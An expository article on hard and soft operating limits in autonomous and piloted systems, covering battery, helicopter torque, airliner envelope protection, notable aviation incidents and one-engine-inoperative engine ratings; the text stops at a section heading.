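# Hard and soft limits in the safety envelopes of autonomous systems: when a controller may exceed nominal limits and how violations are detected

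## Safety envelopes, and what makes a limit hard or soft

A safety envelope is the set of conditions in which a machine may operate. The idea comes from aviation, where the flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads that an aircraft can withstand in combination. Builders of engines, batteries, cars and spacecraft set similar limits. Hard limits must never be exceeded, while soft limits mark the edge of normal use and may be exceeded briefly when staying within them would be more dangerous. When software controls the machine, someone has to specify in advance which limits it may exceed and when.

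The controller is the person, program or trained network that chooses the machine's commands. Sensors measure the machine, the controller picks a command, the machine responds, and the loop repeats. The state is the list of quantities that describe the machine at one moment, such as speed, height and temperature. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop for a spacecraft whose controller is a small neural network. The network learns by trial and error over thousands to millions of simulated runs, guided by a score called the reward. After training, it is usually left unchanged and gives the same command whenever it receives the same observation.

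Because of delay in the control loop, a controller often has to act before the state reaches a limit. A pilot, for example, can only move the controls, and the aircraft's height changes some seconds later.

### Three regions and two kinds of limit

*Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) sorts the states of an aircraft that has lost its propulsion into three regions. The nominal region holds the states of normal operation. The degraded region around it is undesirable but tolerable for a limited time in exceptional circumstances. The border between these two regions is a soft limit, which the controller may cross under stated conditions and with a penalty. The critical region lies beyond the degraded one, and the border between them is a hard limit, which the controller may never cross.

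In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025) model an airliner of the DC-9 type. Its hard limits are 61 metres per second, below which it stalls (the wings no longer hold it up), and 83, which it must not exceed. A margin of 5 metres per second at each end gives soft limits of 66 and 78. At 70 the aircraft is in the nominal region, at 63 in the degraded region, and at 60 in the critical region.

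Hard and soft limits need different tests. One reading of 60 metres per second is enough to show that the aircraft has broken a hard limit. At 63 metres per second the aircraft is in the degraded region, where a violation depends on how long it has been there and how far out it has gone, so one reading shows very little. In their 2026 paper, Mballo and colleagues therefore assign a penalty to every moment in the degraded region, with higher penalties for more dangerous states, and add up the penalties over the whole descent. A violation budget caps the total, so an infinite penalty turns the soft limit into a hard one.

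An exceedance is any period when the system is outside a limit, whether or not that is permitted. A permission is the rule that sets when, how far and for how long the controller may exceed a soft limit.

### A battery and a gearbox

A lithium-ion battery has both hard and soft temperature limits. *Optimal Utilization Strategy of the LiFePO4 Battery Storage* (2021) gives −20 to 60 °C as the acceptable range and 15 to 35 °C as the desired one, in which the battery performs well and ages moderately. Voltage limits are similar. *Accounting for the Effects of Probabilistic Uncertainty During Fast Charging* (2024) uses thresholds of 4.1 volts and 40 °C to limit ageing, while *AI-Driven Prognostics for State of Health Prediction in Li-ion Batteries* (2025) defines overcharging as anything above 4.2 volts per cell. Mballo and colleagues (2025) class the manufacturer's limits on temperature and state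 of charge (how full the battery is) as soft. A battery may exceed them briefly to meet an urgent demand for power, but this shortens its life.

Exceeding a limit can do worse than cause wear, though. Overcharging deposits lithium metal on the electrode, a process called plating, which permanently removes capacity and raises the risk of a short circuit inside the cell. A long series of minor exceedances may therefore create a danger that no single one would have caused, and a rule that permits or forbids each exceedance in isolation will not account for that danger.

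Whether a given number is a hard or soft limit is partly a designer's decision. In *Repair-before-veto control for safe lithium-ion fast charging* (2026), a controller must charge a cell from 15% to 80% without exceeding 45.0 °C. It must do so under nine combinations of outside temperature and cooling condition, without knowing which one applies. A run that reaches 45.1 °C for a second counts as a failure, even though that temperature is well inside the acceptable range above. Designers also tend to set hard limits short of the point of destruction. According to *Mapping safety transitions as batteries degrade* (2024), battery management systems typically set their fault threshold between 60 and 70 °C to keep a margin below the actual safe limit. In that paper's simulations, the zone between safe and critical shrinks as the cell ages, leaving less time to react, so a degraded region that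 suits a new machine may be too generous for an old one.

The second case is helicopter torque, the twisting load that the engines transmit through the gearbox to the rotor. Torque and temperature limits lengthen the engine's life by reducing stress on it, but Mballo and colleagues point out that a pilot may have to exceed them temporarily in a forced landing. The limits may come in tiers. *Helicopter Drive System Load Analysis* (Johnson and Cox, 1974) lists three for the transmission of the OH-6A, a US Army light observation helicopter. The pilot could hold a torque gauge reading of 63.5 psi continuously, 75 psi for five minutes at take-off, and 90 psi, which is 42% above the continuous limit, for ten seconds.

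The maintenance required after an overtorque increases with the torque reached. In its maintenance manual for the 206L-4, another light helicopter, Bell (2011) requires no inspection after an overtorque of up to 110%, and a visual check for damage or deformation between 110 and 120%. Above 120%, Bell (2013) requires mechanics to remove and overhaul the main rotor hub, the mast and the main transmission. These thresholds govern maintenance after an overtorque and do not permit a pilot to fly at 108%, even though mechanics may skip the inspection at that level.

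In July 2019, a Sikorsky S-92A with 13 people aboard inadvertently descended into fog beside an offshore platform off Nova Scotia, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A19A0055*. At 70 feet above the water, the crew pulled the collective lever, which raises both the rotor's lift and the load on the engines, all the way up. Torque reached 146%. The helicopter stopped descending about 13 feet above the water and nobody was hurt, but the operator took it out of service. The crew faced a choice similar to that in a forced landing, between a damaged gearbox and a crash.

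The overload also slowed the rotor to 77% on its gauge. The tail rotor could no longer hold the nose straight, and the helicopter turned uncontrollably through more than two full circles. The generators dropped out, which shut down several displays. This flight alone can't show whether a gentler pull would have been enough, but it does show that exceeding a soft limit can endanger the aircraft in flight as well as add maintenance costs.

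### Three meanings of "soft"

Engineers use the phrase "soft constraint" for three different things, and the papers do not always make clear which one they mean.

The torque limit is soft in the simplest sense, because the machine can tolerate a brief violation whichever controller is flying it. A short exceedance adds wear or expense but causes no immediate failure. Long or repeated exceedances may not be tolerable, so the designer has to restrict them by adding a budget for exceedances and a hard limit behind the soft one.

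In optimisation, "soft" often describes a hard limit that the designer has loosened so that the program can find an answer. Many controllers choose each command by solving an optimisation problem, and sometimes the problem has no solution. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second may brake no harder than 3 metres per second squared and must stop before an obstacle 50 metres ahead. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 3), or about 67 metres, so no command satisfies both limits and the program returns nothing just when the car needs to brake. The usual remedy is to add a slack variable to a constraint. This variable measures how far the answer exceeds the limit, and the program keeps it as small as possible. With slack on the braking limit, the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is uncomfortable for passengers but stops it in time. With slack on the obstacle limit instead, the program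 accepts as valid a solution in which the car hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second.

Loosening a limit in this way ensures that the controller will have a command to send, but not that the machine, or anyone in front of it, can withstand the result. In their 2025 paper, Mballo and colleagues draw this distinction between their soft limits, which have a bounded allowance, and limits that a designer relaxes to avoid an unsolvable problem.

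The word has a third use in machine learning, where a soft constraint is often a penalty applied during training. The designer subtracts points each time the network breaks a limit, and the network learns to avoid breaking it only when the lost points outweigh the gains, and only in the situations that training included. The finished network no longer computes the penalty. Mballo and colleagues conclude that the method offers "no guarantees at deployment", and this holds even where the limit is as strict as a ban on collisions. Hobbs and colleagues therefore use run-time assurance to enforce hard limits instead of relying on the trained network, so that a monitor can change or replace the network's commands during operation.

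### Too stiff, or too yielding

The simplest design has one fixed limit and no exceptions. *Modular converter system for low-cost off-grid energy storage* (2014) describes such a design, in which sensors sample each second-hand battery cell 5,000 times a second, and a breach of any limit immediately shuts down the power module and isolates the cell. A fixed limit is safe only if enforcing it leaves the machine in a safe condition. This rule is sensible in stationary storage, where losing one cell does little harm. In an electric aircraft just above the runway, the same shutdown could protect the battery but cause a crash.

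Using a model of a DC-9 landing without propulsion, Mballo and colleagues computed the starting points from which some control strategy could guarantee a safe landing even in worst-case wind. The aircraft starts no higher than 40 metres, may descend no more steeply than three degrees, and must touch down sinking at no more than 0.91 metres per second. From above roughly 22 metres, no strategy could guarantee a safe landing while keeping the speed between 66 and 78 metres per second throughout. The aircraft had to spend part of the descent in the degraded region outside that range.

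Part of the reason is probably that the pilot has to flatten the descent before touchdown, while drag takes away speed that the aircraft cannot regain without engine power. At 78 metres per second on a three-degree path, the aircraft sinks at about 4.1 metres per second, more than four times the touchdown limit, so the pilot has to flatten the path to less than one degree. The model has only three state variables and assumes the least favourable wind, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a real crew would face this choice. It does show that the choice can arise, and that strictly applying the cautious limit would then rule out every guaranteed landing.

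Johnson and Cox reanalysed 216 hours of recordings from OH-6A helicopters on combat flights in Vietnam and found about 40 times as many torque exceedances as in two other Army types. During manoeuvres, the OH-6A tended to operate beyond its limits almost continuously. On 48 occasions it exceeded even the ten-second limit of 90 psi, for a little over three seconds on average. Although this was a tiny share of the flying time, Johnson and Cox concluded that such overloads had reduced the transmission's reliability and life. They inferred this from the recorded loads rather than from a count of failed gearboxes, so the extent of the damage is uncertain.

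The OH-6A's engine was rated at 317 horsepower, but the transmission's usable power was 214.5. Only a mark on a gauge and the restraint of a pilot under fire kept the engine within the transmission's limit. Although the helicopter had tiered limits with set times, pilots exceeded them whenever they wanted more power, and a limit that is always exceeded on demand doesn't change what the controller does. The penalty scheme for emergency landings has a similar result. When the penalty for degraded operation is zero, the soft limit applies only at touchdown, and the budget no longer restricts how long the aircraft stays in the degraded region before then.

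### The parts of a workable permission

A permission needs a trigger, a ceiling, a clock or budget, a monitor, a way back and a record.

The trigger is the condition that permits the controller to exceed a nominal limit, such as an engine failure or an imminent collision. The controller should not be able to cause the trigger or declare it when convenient. This is especially important for a trained network rewarded for speed or output, which may learn to seek out any condition that allows more of either.

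The ceiling is the hard limit beyond the soft one. Without it, the machine would be permitted to exceed the soft limit with no defined bound on how far it may go.

A clock limits how long each exceedance lasts, while a budget limits their total duration. A budget for the whole flight does not reset, but if a ten-second allowance resets every minute, a controller can operate at the top tier for ten minutes of every hour without breaking the rule.

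The monitor determines whether the machine has exceeded a limit or is about to, and it can only check quantities that are measured. The OH-6A recordings did not include turbine outlet temperature, so Johnson and Cox could not readily establish how often the engines had overheated. They recommended monitoring it in future surveys.

The mildest way to return a machine to the nominal region is relief, an action that lowers the demand on the machine, such as reducing the charging current, and leaves the main controller in charge. If relief is not enough, a backup controller, which is a simpler program that engineers trust more, can take over. The backup controller can only help while the machine is still in the recoverable set, the states from which it can keep the machine inside every hard limit, so it has to take over before the machine reaches a hard limit. In the DC-9 study, a landing counts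 as successful only if the aircraft is inside the soft limits at touchdown, even if it exceeded them during the descent.

Finally, someone has to record each overload. Bell requires another thorough inspection of the rotor, mast and transmission mounts 25 flying hours after an overtorque, which is possible only if someone recorded the overtorque. The record also matters in the next emergency. In the 2026 paper, Mballo and colleagues argue that degraded operation should be penalized more heavily on an aircraft whose components are near the end of their fatigue life. An operator who has lost track of past overloads cannot set that penalty reliably.

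## Airliner flight controls: limits the pilot cannot pass and limits the pilot can override

In most recent airliners, computers read the movement of the pilot's stick or column and send electrical signals to the actuators that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. This arrangement, called fly-by-wire, replaces the mechanical link between the pilot's controls and those surfaces. Since every command passes through a computer, the manufacturer has to choose what happens when a pilot asks for more than the envelope allows. Airbus mostly treats the edge of the envelope as a hard limit, which the pilot cannot pass however hard they pull, while Boeing treats it as a soft limit, which the pilot can pass by using more force.

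### From the stick to the control surface

Airbus calls the rules that its flight control computers follow when everything works "normal law". According to Airbus (2023), normal law keeps the aircraft within bounds on speed, pitch (how far the nose points up or down), bank (how far the wings tilt), angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing) and load factor (the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight, which is 1 g in level flight). It can also add thrust when the aircraft is running short of energy.

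Suppose the pilot sees high ground ahead and pulls the stick all the way back. In simplified terms, the computer treats the pull as a request for a load factor rather than for a position of the elevator (the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose). It caps the request at the lowest load factor allowed by the 2.5 g, angle-of-attack and pitch bounds at that moment. Then it moves the elevator, measures the resulting load factor and corrects the elevator, many times a second. The same full pull gives 2.5 g at high speed but less at low speed, where the wing would stall before producing that much lift.

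The Airbus A321 limits angle of attack in two stages, according to Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU (2015). If the pilot lets go of the stick, the computers bring the aircraft back to the inner limit, AlphaProt. The outer limit, AlphaMax, is the highest angle the pilot can reach, and only by holding the stick fully back. Both limits fall as the Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) rises. The high-speed protection on the A350 works in a similar way.

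| Quantity | Bound in Airbus normal law |
|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps and landing gear up | −1 g to 2.5 g |
| Pitch | 15° nose down to 30° nose up |
| Bank | 67° |
| Angle of attack, A321 at Mach 0.675 | 4.2° with the stick released, 5.8° with the stick fully back |
| Speed, A350 | Below maximum operating speed with the stick released, 10 knots below design dive speed with the stick fully forward |

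The Airbus design also has soft limits. A pilot may stay between AlphaProt and AlphaMax, the hard limit, only while he keeps pulling back on the stick. The limits also overlap. A level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is about 2.56 g at 67°, so the bank limit and the load limit stop the pilot at almost the same turn. EASA, the European regulator, noted from its work on the A380 that other protections could hold the negative load factor to less than the load limiter allowed. For the A350, it wanted the conditions under which this could happen to be specified.

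Ordinary airworthiness rules did not cover flight controls that limit the pilot. *Special Conditions* (2014), issued by the FAA, the US regulator, therefore set separate requirements for the A350-900's system, which stops the pilot from exceeding the load factor limit "inadvertently or intentionally". The A350 also had to move smoothly from normal flight into the protected mode and keep enough room to manoeuvre, and a failure of the protection was not allowed to create a hazard. The FAA was still using special conditions for the A321neo XLR in 2024.

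### Between 2.5 g and breakage

The figure of 2.5 g comes from the rules on structural strength. For an aircraft with a maximum take-off weight of W pounds, the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR 25.337* sets the limit load factor, the highest that designers must expect in service, at no less than

n = 2.1 + 24,000 / (W + 10,000)

and never below 2.5. For an A321 of 85,000 kilograms, or about 187,000 pounds, the formula gives 2.22, so the floor of 2.5 applies. It applies to every aircraft above 50,000 pounds, which takes in nearly all jet airliners.

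At that load the structure must not suffer harmful permanent deformation. A separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Strength and deformation* (2010), requires designers to multiply the limit load by 1.5. The structure must carry this ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. For an airliner designed to 2.5 g, the ultimate load is 3.75 g.

The band from 2.5 to 3.75 g is a degraded region, in the sense used earlier for batteries and gearboxes. The aircraft may be bent and need inspection afterward, but the rules require it to hold together. Above 3.75 g there is no such guarantee, although a particular aircraft may well survive. Airbus sets its hard limit at 2.5 g, the bottom of this band, while Boeing lets the pilot enter it.

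The 50% margin has to cover stronger gusts than expected, manufacturing flaws and errors in the load calculations, as well as pilots who pull too hard. If a pilot deliberately uses the margin, some of it may already have been taken up by one of the other causes.

The load-factor rule also accommodates designs like Airbus's by letting a manufacturer use a lower limit load factor if the aircraft has features that make it impossible to exceed. An airliner designed for 2.3 g on this basis would need to survive only 3.45 g. This saves weight, but the structure then relies on the limiter, and if the limiter fails, the pilot has less margin than in an older aircraft.

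### The case for each design

The aviation magazine Airways sums up Boeing's approach on the 777 and 787 as "command, don't constrain". As the aircraft nears a limit, the controls become harder to move, and a shaking column or an alarm warns the pilot. The pilot can push past a soft stop, a point in the control's travel where the force needed to move it rises sharply, and the computers carry out the command.

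The argument for a fixed limit is that it is quick and simple to use. A pilot who meets a mountain or a sudden downdraught can pull the stick to its stop at once and get the most performance the limit allows, without watching an instrument or judging how close the limit is. With an overridable limit, the pilot has to judge how hard to pull while frightened and short of time. Pulling too little wastes available performance, and pulling too much can stall the aircraft or bend its structure. A fixed limit also protects a crew that has not noticed the danger. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), by the French investigation agency BEA, describes an Air France A321 that lost speed on its approach to Paris in July 2012 without the crew noticing. The protection triggered, and the aircraft was not damaged.

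Supporters of Boeing's approach can cite the rare case in which 2.5 g is too little. In three seconds from level flight, an aircraft pulling 2.5 g climbs about 66 metres, and one pulling 3.75 g climbs about 121 metres (half the acceleration above 1 g times the time squared, assuming the load builds up instantly). The extra 55 metres could be enough to clear a ridge. The S-92A crew off Nova Scotia overrode a similar limit on torque.

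But an airliner can reach 3.75 g only if its wing can produce enough lift. Maximum lift grows with the square of speed, so this takes at least 1.94 times the stall speed. An airliner on approach typically flies at about 1.3 times its stall speed, where the wing can produce at most 1.69 g (1.3²) before it stalls. Near the ground at low speed, the wing therefore reaches its angle-of-attack limit well before 2.5 g, and overriding the load factor limit would not let the pilot pull any harder. The override matters mainly at high speed, when the pilot is recovering from a dive or swerving to avoid a collision.

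The industry has not settled whether limits should be hard or soft. SKYbrary's *SE040*, a summary of an industry safety programme, calls for makers of new aircraft to provide low-speed protection, compensation for uneven thrust, and bank protection "using hard or soft limits".

### China Airlines Flight 006

Defenders of the overridable limit usually cite the case of a Boeing 747SP that nearly crashed into the Pacific on 19 February 1985. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the flight from the data recorder and interviews with the crew.

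The aircraft was at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The captain left the autopilot on and did not use the rudder. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it could resist the uneven thrust only with the ailerons and spoilers. The aircraft slowed, and although the autopilot turned the control wheel as far left as it could, the aircraft still rolled slowly to the right. When the captain disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over completely, its nose dropped as far as 69° below the horizon, and it fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. In cloud, the captain no longer knew which way up he was. He recovered control at about 9,500 feet, after he could see the horizon.

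During the descent, the recorder measured 4.8 g at 30,552 feet and 5.1 g at 19,083 feet. The second figure comes from a damaged stretch of tape that the NTSB recovered, but the data on either side are consistent with it. The loads tore off the outer parts of both horizontal stabilisers (the small wings at the tail), broke the locks that held up the landing gear, and left the wingtips bent upward by two to three inches. The aircraft landed in San Francisco, and two of the 274 people aboard had serious injuries.

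The aircraft survived 5.1 g, well above the 3.75 g at which it was allowed to break, partly because it was light. It weighed about 440,000 pounds, so the total lift at 5.1 g was about 2.24 million pounds. On an aircraft at the type's maximum take-off weight, roughly 700,000 pounds, the same lift would produce 3.2 g, which is above the limit load but below the ultimate load. This comparison is rough, because the stress in a wing also depends on where the fuel is, and parts of the tail did fail.

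The flight does show that the structural reserve exists and that an airliner can come home after using it. Whether the crew needed it is another matter. For a dive at constant speed V and angle γ, the height lost in pulling out at load factor n is

h = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 240 metres per second and 68°, a steady pull of 5 g takes about 850 metres. At 2.5 g it takes about 2,050 metres, or 6,700 feet, and at 300 metres per second about 10,500 feet. The lower of the two peaks came with 19,000 feet of air still below. On height alone, then, a 2.5 g limit would probably have left room. The calculation ignores the speed that the aircraft would have gained during a gentler recovery, and a captain who could not see the horizon was not going to fly a steady pull-out anyway.

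The captain's hard pulling also caused problems. Soon after the first peak, the recorder showed airspeeds between 54 and 110 knots, well below the aircraft's level-flight stall speed of about 155. An angle-of-attack limit might have kept the wing flying through that part of the descent, and a bank limit might have stopped the roll before it became a dive. The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments. The accident is a poor test of Boeing's modern design because the 747SP has no fly-by-wire protection or computer-generated soft stops. The crew also said they neither heard the overspeed warning nor felt the stall warning during the descent.

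If an Airbus had somehow reached the same attitude, its pilot apparently could not have pulled 5 g. According to The Wise Pilot's *Abnormal Attitudes Law*, a page for trainee pilots, an Airbus that passes 125° of bank or 30° nose down drops every protection except the load factor limit.

### When the computer has the wrong numbers

A limit that the pilot cannot override is only as reliable as the measurement it uses. The angle-of-attack measurement is the weak point because its sensors are small vanes on the outside of the fuselage that can freeze, and their signals pass through other units that can fail.

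On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of its three air-data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, while the other two worked normally. The flight control computers compared the angles of attack from all three units and usually averaged the first two. If either of those two strayed too far from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This method handled a single spike well but failed when several spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. Two minutes after the trouble began, the computers treated a false angle as real and pushed the nose down.

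The command lasted less than two seconds. It threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The design flaw had appeared only once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. The ATSB found that this was within the probability that certification allows for an event this severe. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulation had missed the flaw. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm.

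The second incident is a harder problem for the designer, because comparing the sensors made things worse. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people aboard was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5°. This was harmless for several minutes, but AlphaProt fell as the Mach number rose, and at Mach 0.675 it was 4.2°, below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down to escape a stall that was not happening. The co-pilot pulled the stick back by up to three-quarters of its travel, but the aircraft still reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet per minute. The captain then took over and levelled off with the stick fully back, about 4,000 feet below where the trouble began.

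About a minute into the event, the computers rejected the only working sensor because it disagreed with the other two. For most of the next hour, the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to fly level. According to the BFU's account, this worked because pulling the stick raises the requested angle of attack from the lower bound, AlphaProt, towards the upper bound, AlphaMax. The nose stops dropping when the requested angle matches the frozen 4.5°. If the aircraft had flown fast enough to bring AlphaMax below 4.5°, even a full pull would not have stopped the nose from dropping. Airbus warned operators of this a month later.

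On the advice of technicians on the ground, the crew disabled the protection by switching off a second air-data unit. This left the flight controls with too little reliable data, so they changed from normal law to alternate law, which keeps only some protections. The nose-down command stopped, and the autopilot worked again. Direct law, the level below alternate law, has no protections. Airbus (2023) accepts that pilots have to keep the aircraft's limits in mind in alternate law, though since 2020 it has made more protections and alerts available there. It has also developed a back-up airspeed calculated from angle of attack, weight and load factor.

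An Airbus limit is therefore hard only while the computers accept their data as valid. According to Airbus, normal law stays active after any single failure, but certain multiple failures can remove some or all of its protections. Pilots who have relied on the limits for years then have to stay within them by hand, probably in bad weather and with several warnings showing. The Lufthansa case also shows that a crew can override a hard limit by switching off the protection's sources of data, but this crew needed nearly an hour and a text conversation with maintenance to find that out. EASA (2012) had published an emergency procedure for blocked sensors on this family of aircraft two years earlier, which called for switching off two of the three units, but the 2014 crew searched their handbook and found nothing that fitted.

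Frozen sensors can also hide a real stall. Flight Safety Foundation describes the crash of an Airbus A320 near Perpignan in November 2008, during a check flight before the aircraft changed hands. When the crew slowed down at low altitude for a test, they did not know that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all seven aboard.

A soft limit fed the same faulty data would shake the column or make it harder to move for no reason, but the pilot could override it. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because a pilot who gets a false stall warning in cloud still has to work out that it is false.

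### The 89% figure

Airbus (2023) claims that loss-of-control accidents "have been reduced by 89%" on the latest aircraft with envelope protection, but does not state the baseline. The comparison appears in Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which sorts jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, introduced electronic displays and flight management computers, and the fourth, from 1988, introduced fly-by-wire with envelope protection. Per million flights, the fourth generation has 91% fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents than the third, and 89% fewer that destroyed the aircraft or left it not worth repairing.

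The figure does not show which manufacturer's approach is safer, because generation 4 includes the Boeing 777 and 787 as well as Airbus aircraft. Airbus aircraft made 79% of the generation's flights in 2025, so the average mostly reflects hard limits, but Airbus does not publish separate rates for the two designs. The figure shows at most that aircraft with some form of protection lose control less often.

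The comparison also covers the aircraft's whole service lives, and generation 3 did more of its flying in the 1980s and 1990s, when training and oversight were weaker. An earlier Airbus page, *Accident Rates*, gave the fall in fatal accidents as 90%, based on 257 million generation 4 flights up to the end of 2023. Two years later the total was 293 million. With no new accidents, that growth alone would turn a rate 90% below generation 3's into one 91% below. Generation 4 had no fatal loss-of-control accidents during the last decade, which is impressive, but it also means that the percentage depends on a small number of older crashes.

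The figure also depends on which accidents Airbus counts. Airbus excludes test and acceptance flights, and therefore the Perpignan crash. It puts accidents caused mainly by a failed system or component in a separate category, which would presumably include an accident like that of Qantas 72. If a protection crashes an aircraft because of a faulty sensor, the accident may therefore never count against the protection. The definitions could also count against generation 3, which includes the 737 MAX. The figure depends partly on how Airbus classified that type's two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which followed false angle-of-attack data.

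Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture with part of the general improvement. One rough way to allow for these factors is to compare loss of control with runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, because envelope protection does little to prevent them. Fatal excursions fell by 60% from generation 3 to generation 4. If newer aircraft and better operators had also cut loss of control by 60%, 40% of the old rate would be left, but the actual figure is 9%. By this estimate, something specific to loss of control removed about three-quarters of the remainder. The baseline is debatable, because Airbus attributes part of the fall in excursions to fly-by-wire and energy management too. Still, envelope protection has probably prevented many accidents, but is unlikely to account for the whole 89%.

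### Limits that move with the aircraft

Current airliners have static limits, which designers calculate for an undamaged aircraft. After the dive in 1985, the China Airlines captain told controllers "Condition normal now" and started to climb back towards his cruising height, although at least ten feet of the left stabiliser was missing. A computer with fixed limits would not have accounted for the damage either, and would still have allowed him 2.5 g.

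Researchers have worked on protections that recalculate the envelope in flight. The computer compares control movements with the resulting accelerations to estimate how much lift and control the aircraft has left. It then calculates new limits on speed, bank and load factor, and sends them to the control law and the pilot's displays. For example, if damage removes a fifth of a wing's maximum lift, the stall speed rises by a factor of 1/√0.8, or about 12%. On the 747SP of 1985, the stall speed would have risen from 155 knots to about 173.

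Some of this work also sends the bounds to the stick, which stiffens or vibrates as the pilot nears them. An ordinary Airbus sidestick gets its feel from a spring, so the pilot cannot tell by hand whether the computers are carrying out the full command or limiting it. A stick that resists at the current bound lets the pilot feel where the limit is, and that it has moved, without looking down. The new bound will be less certain than the old one because a computer estimates it from a damaged aircraft, perhaps with damaged sensors. That is a reason to let the pilot push through it, since the stick would otherwise enforce a false limit as firmly as the flight computers did on the Lufthansa A321.

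## Running an engine past its normal limits in an emergency

The question of when to exceed a normal limit applies to engines as well as to flight-control protections. The damage from exceeding a limit is easier to measure in engines, because engineers can run one too hot or too fast on a test stand, then take it apart and inspect it. Regulators have written one emergency permission for engines in great detail, which applies when a helicopter with two or more engines loses one of them. The crew may then draw more power from a remaining engine than it could deliver routinely.

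The permission consists of two power levels, the 30-second and 2-minute one-engine-inoperative ratings. The FAA created them in 1996, nearly twelve years after a US aerospace trade association petitioned for them. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (1996), how much a helicopter may carry is limited by the power it has left if an engine fails during take-off or landing. With more emergency power, an operator can fly heavier loads from existing sites, or the same loads from smaller ones. The FAA expected this to leave safety unchanged.

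By a rough calculation, 10% more emergency power supports about 6.6% more weight, or 330 kilograms on a 5,000-kilogram helicopter, because the ideal power needed to hover rises with weight to the power of 1.5. An operator can leave that weight off to make the helicopter safer, or carry it to earn more at about the old level of risk, in which case the crew depends on the emergency power.

### After the engine fails

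The FAA's *Guidance for 30-Second and 2-Minute One-Engine-Inoperative (OEI) Ratings* (2009) explains what emergency power is for when a helicopter engine fails at the take-off decision point, the last moment at which the crew can choose between landing and flying on. The 30-second power lifts the helicopter clear of obstacles, or lets it settle back safely if the crew rejects the take-off. If the crew continues, the 2-minute power then takes the helicopter to a safe height and speed, after which the crew flies on at a lower emergency rating. The FAA published revised definitions of all five OEI ratings in the Federal Register (2008).

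| One-engine-inoperative rating | Longest single use | Uses in one flight | Inspection afterward, by definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second | 30 seconds | Up to three | Mandatory |
| 2-minute | 2 minutes | Up to three | Mandatory |
| 2½-minute | 2½ minutes | No number given | None stated |
| 30-minute | 30 minutes | One | None stated |
| Continuous | Time needed to complete the flight | No number given | None stated |

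The trigger for emergency power is the failure or shutdown of an engine, which a crew has little reason to cause. For lighter helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires equipment that activates the 30-second power automatically, so the pilot does not have to. One commenter on the 1996 rule said that operators who carry external loads might count the emergency power towards the performance that a separate rule requires of them. The FAA agreed that this was possible but did not change the rule's text.

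An engine reaches an emergency level as soon as it exceeds any one limit of the level below. Suppose the 2-minute rating allows a gas temperature of 850 °C and a torque of 105%. An engine running at 851 °C and 98% torque is already using its 30-second rating, even though it is producing less torque than the 2-minute rating allows. On a hot day, or with a worn engine, the crew may therefore use up the time allowed at the higher rating without getting the extra power.

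### A hard limit on power and a soft limit on time

While the 30-second power is on, an automatic control has to keep the engine within the limits of that rating, which may include torque, output shaft speed, gas temperature and the speed of the gas producer (the part of the engine that supplies hot gas to the power turbine). The FAA gives two reasons for making this automatic. The pilot is too busy to watch the gauges, and the engine may already have used most or all of its design margin, so exceeding the limits could destroy it when another engine has failed.

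When the FAA consulted on revising the rule in 2007, the engine maker General Electric asked it to clarify that a pilot could exceed the power limit in an emergency. According to the Federal Register, the FAA answered that the power should be under automatic control and should not exceed its limit.

The FAA, by contrast, tells designers not to build in a cut-off at 30 seconds, because the pilot may need longer to land safely. It bases this on a general flying rule, 14 CFR 91.3(b) (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from any rule in Part 91 "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot must send the FAA a written report if the agency asks for one.

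The permission in 91.3(b) is broad, but it covers only rules about operating aircraft, not building them. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a chapter of its manual for pilots, applies it to the general rules and the flight rules of part 91. The general rules require pilots to follow the operating limits in the flight manual, which is presumably why a pilot may exceed the 30-second limit in an emergency. A pilot can therefore lawfully hold the emergency power for 45 seconds, but the rule does not make the engine's computer allow more power.

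Physics also supports treating power and time differently. Hot turbine blades stretch slowly under load, a process called creep, and the damage grows roughly in proportion to time but much faster with temperature. Engineers often estimate it with the Larson–Miller relation, in which

T × (20 + log₁₀ t)

stays constant for a given stress, where T is the metal's temperature in kelvin and t is the number of hours until it breaks. A blade that would last 10 hours at 1,300 kelvin would last only about 4.8 hours at 1,320. Holding the power for 40 seconds instead of 30 thus uses a third more of the blade's life, while running 20 degrees hotter uses twice as much. At higher temperatures still, the metal can begin to melt, and the engine may fail before the pilot can react.

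### Counting, recording and inspecting

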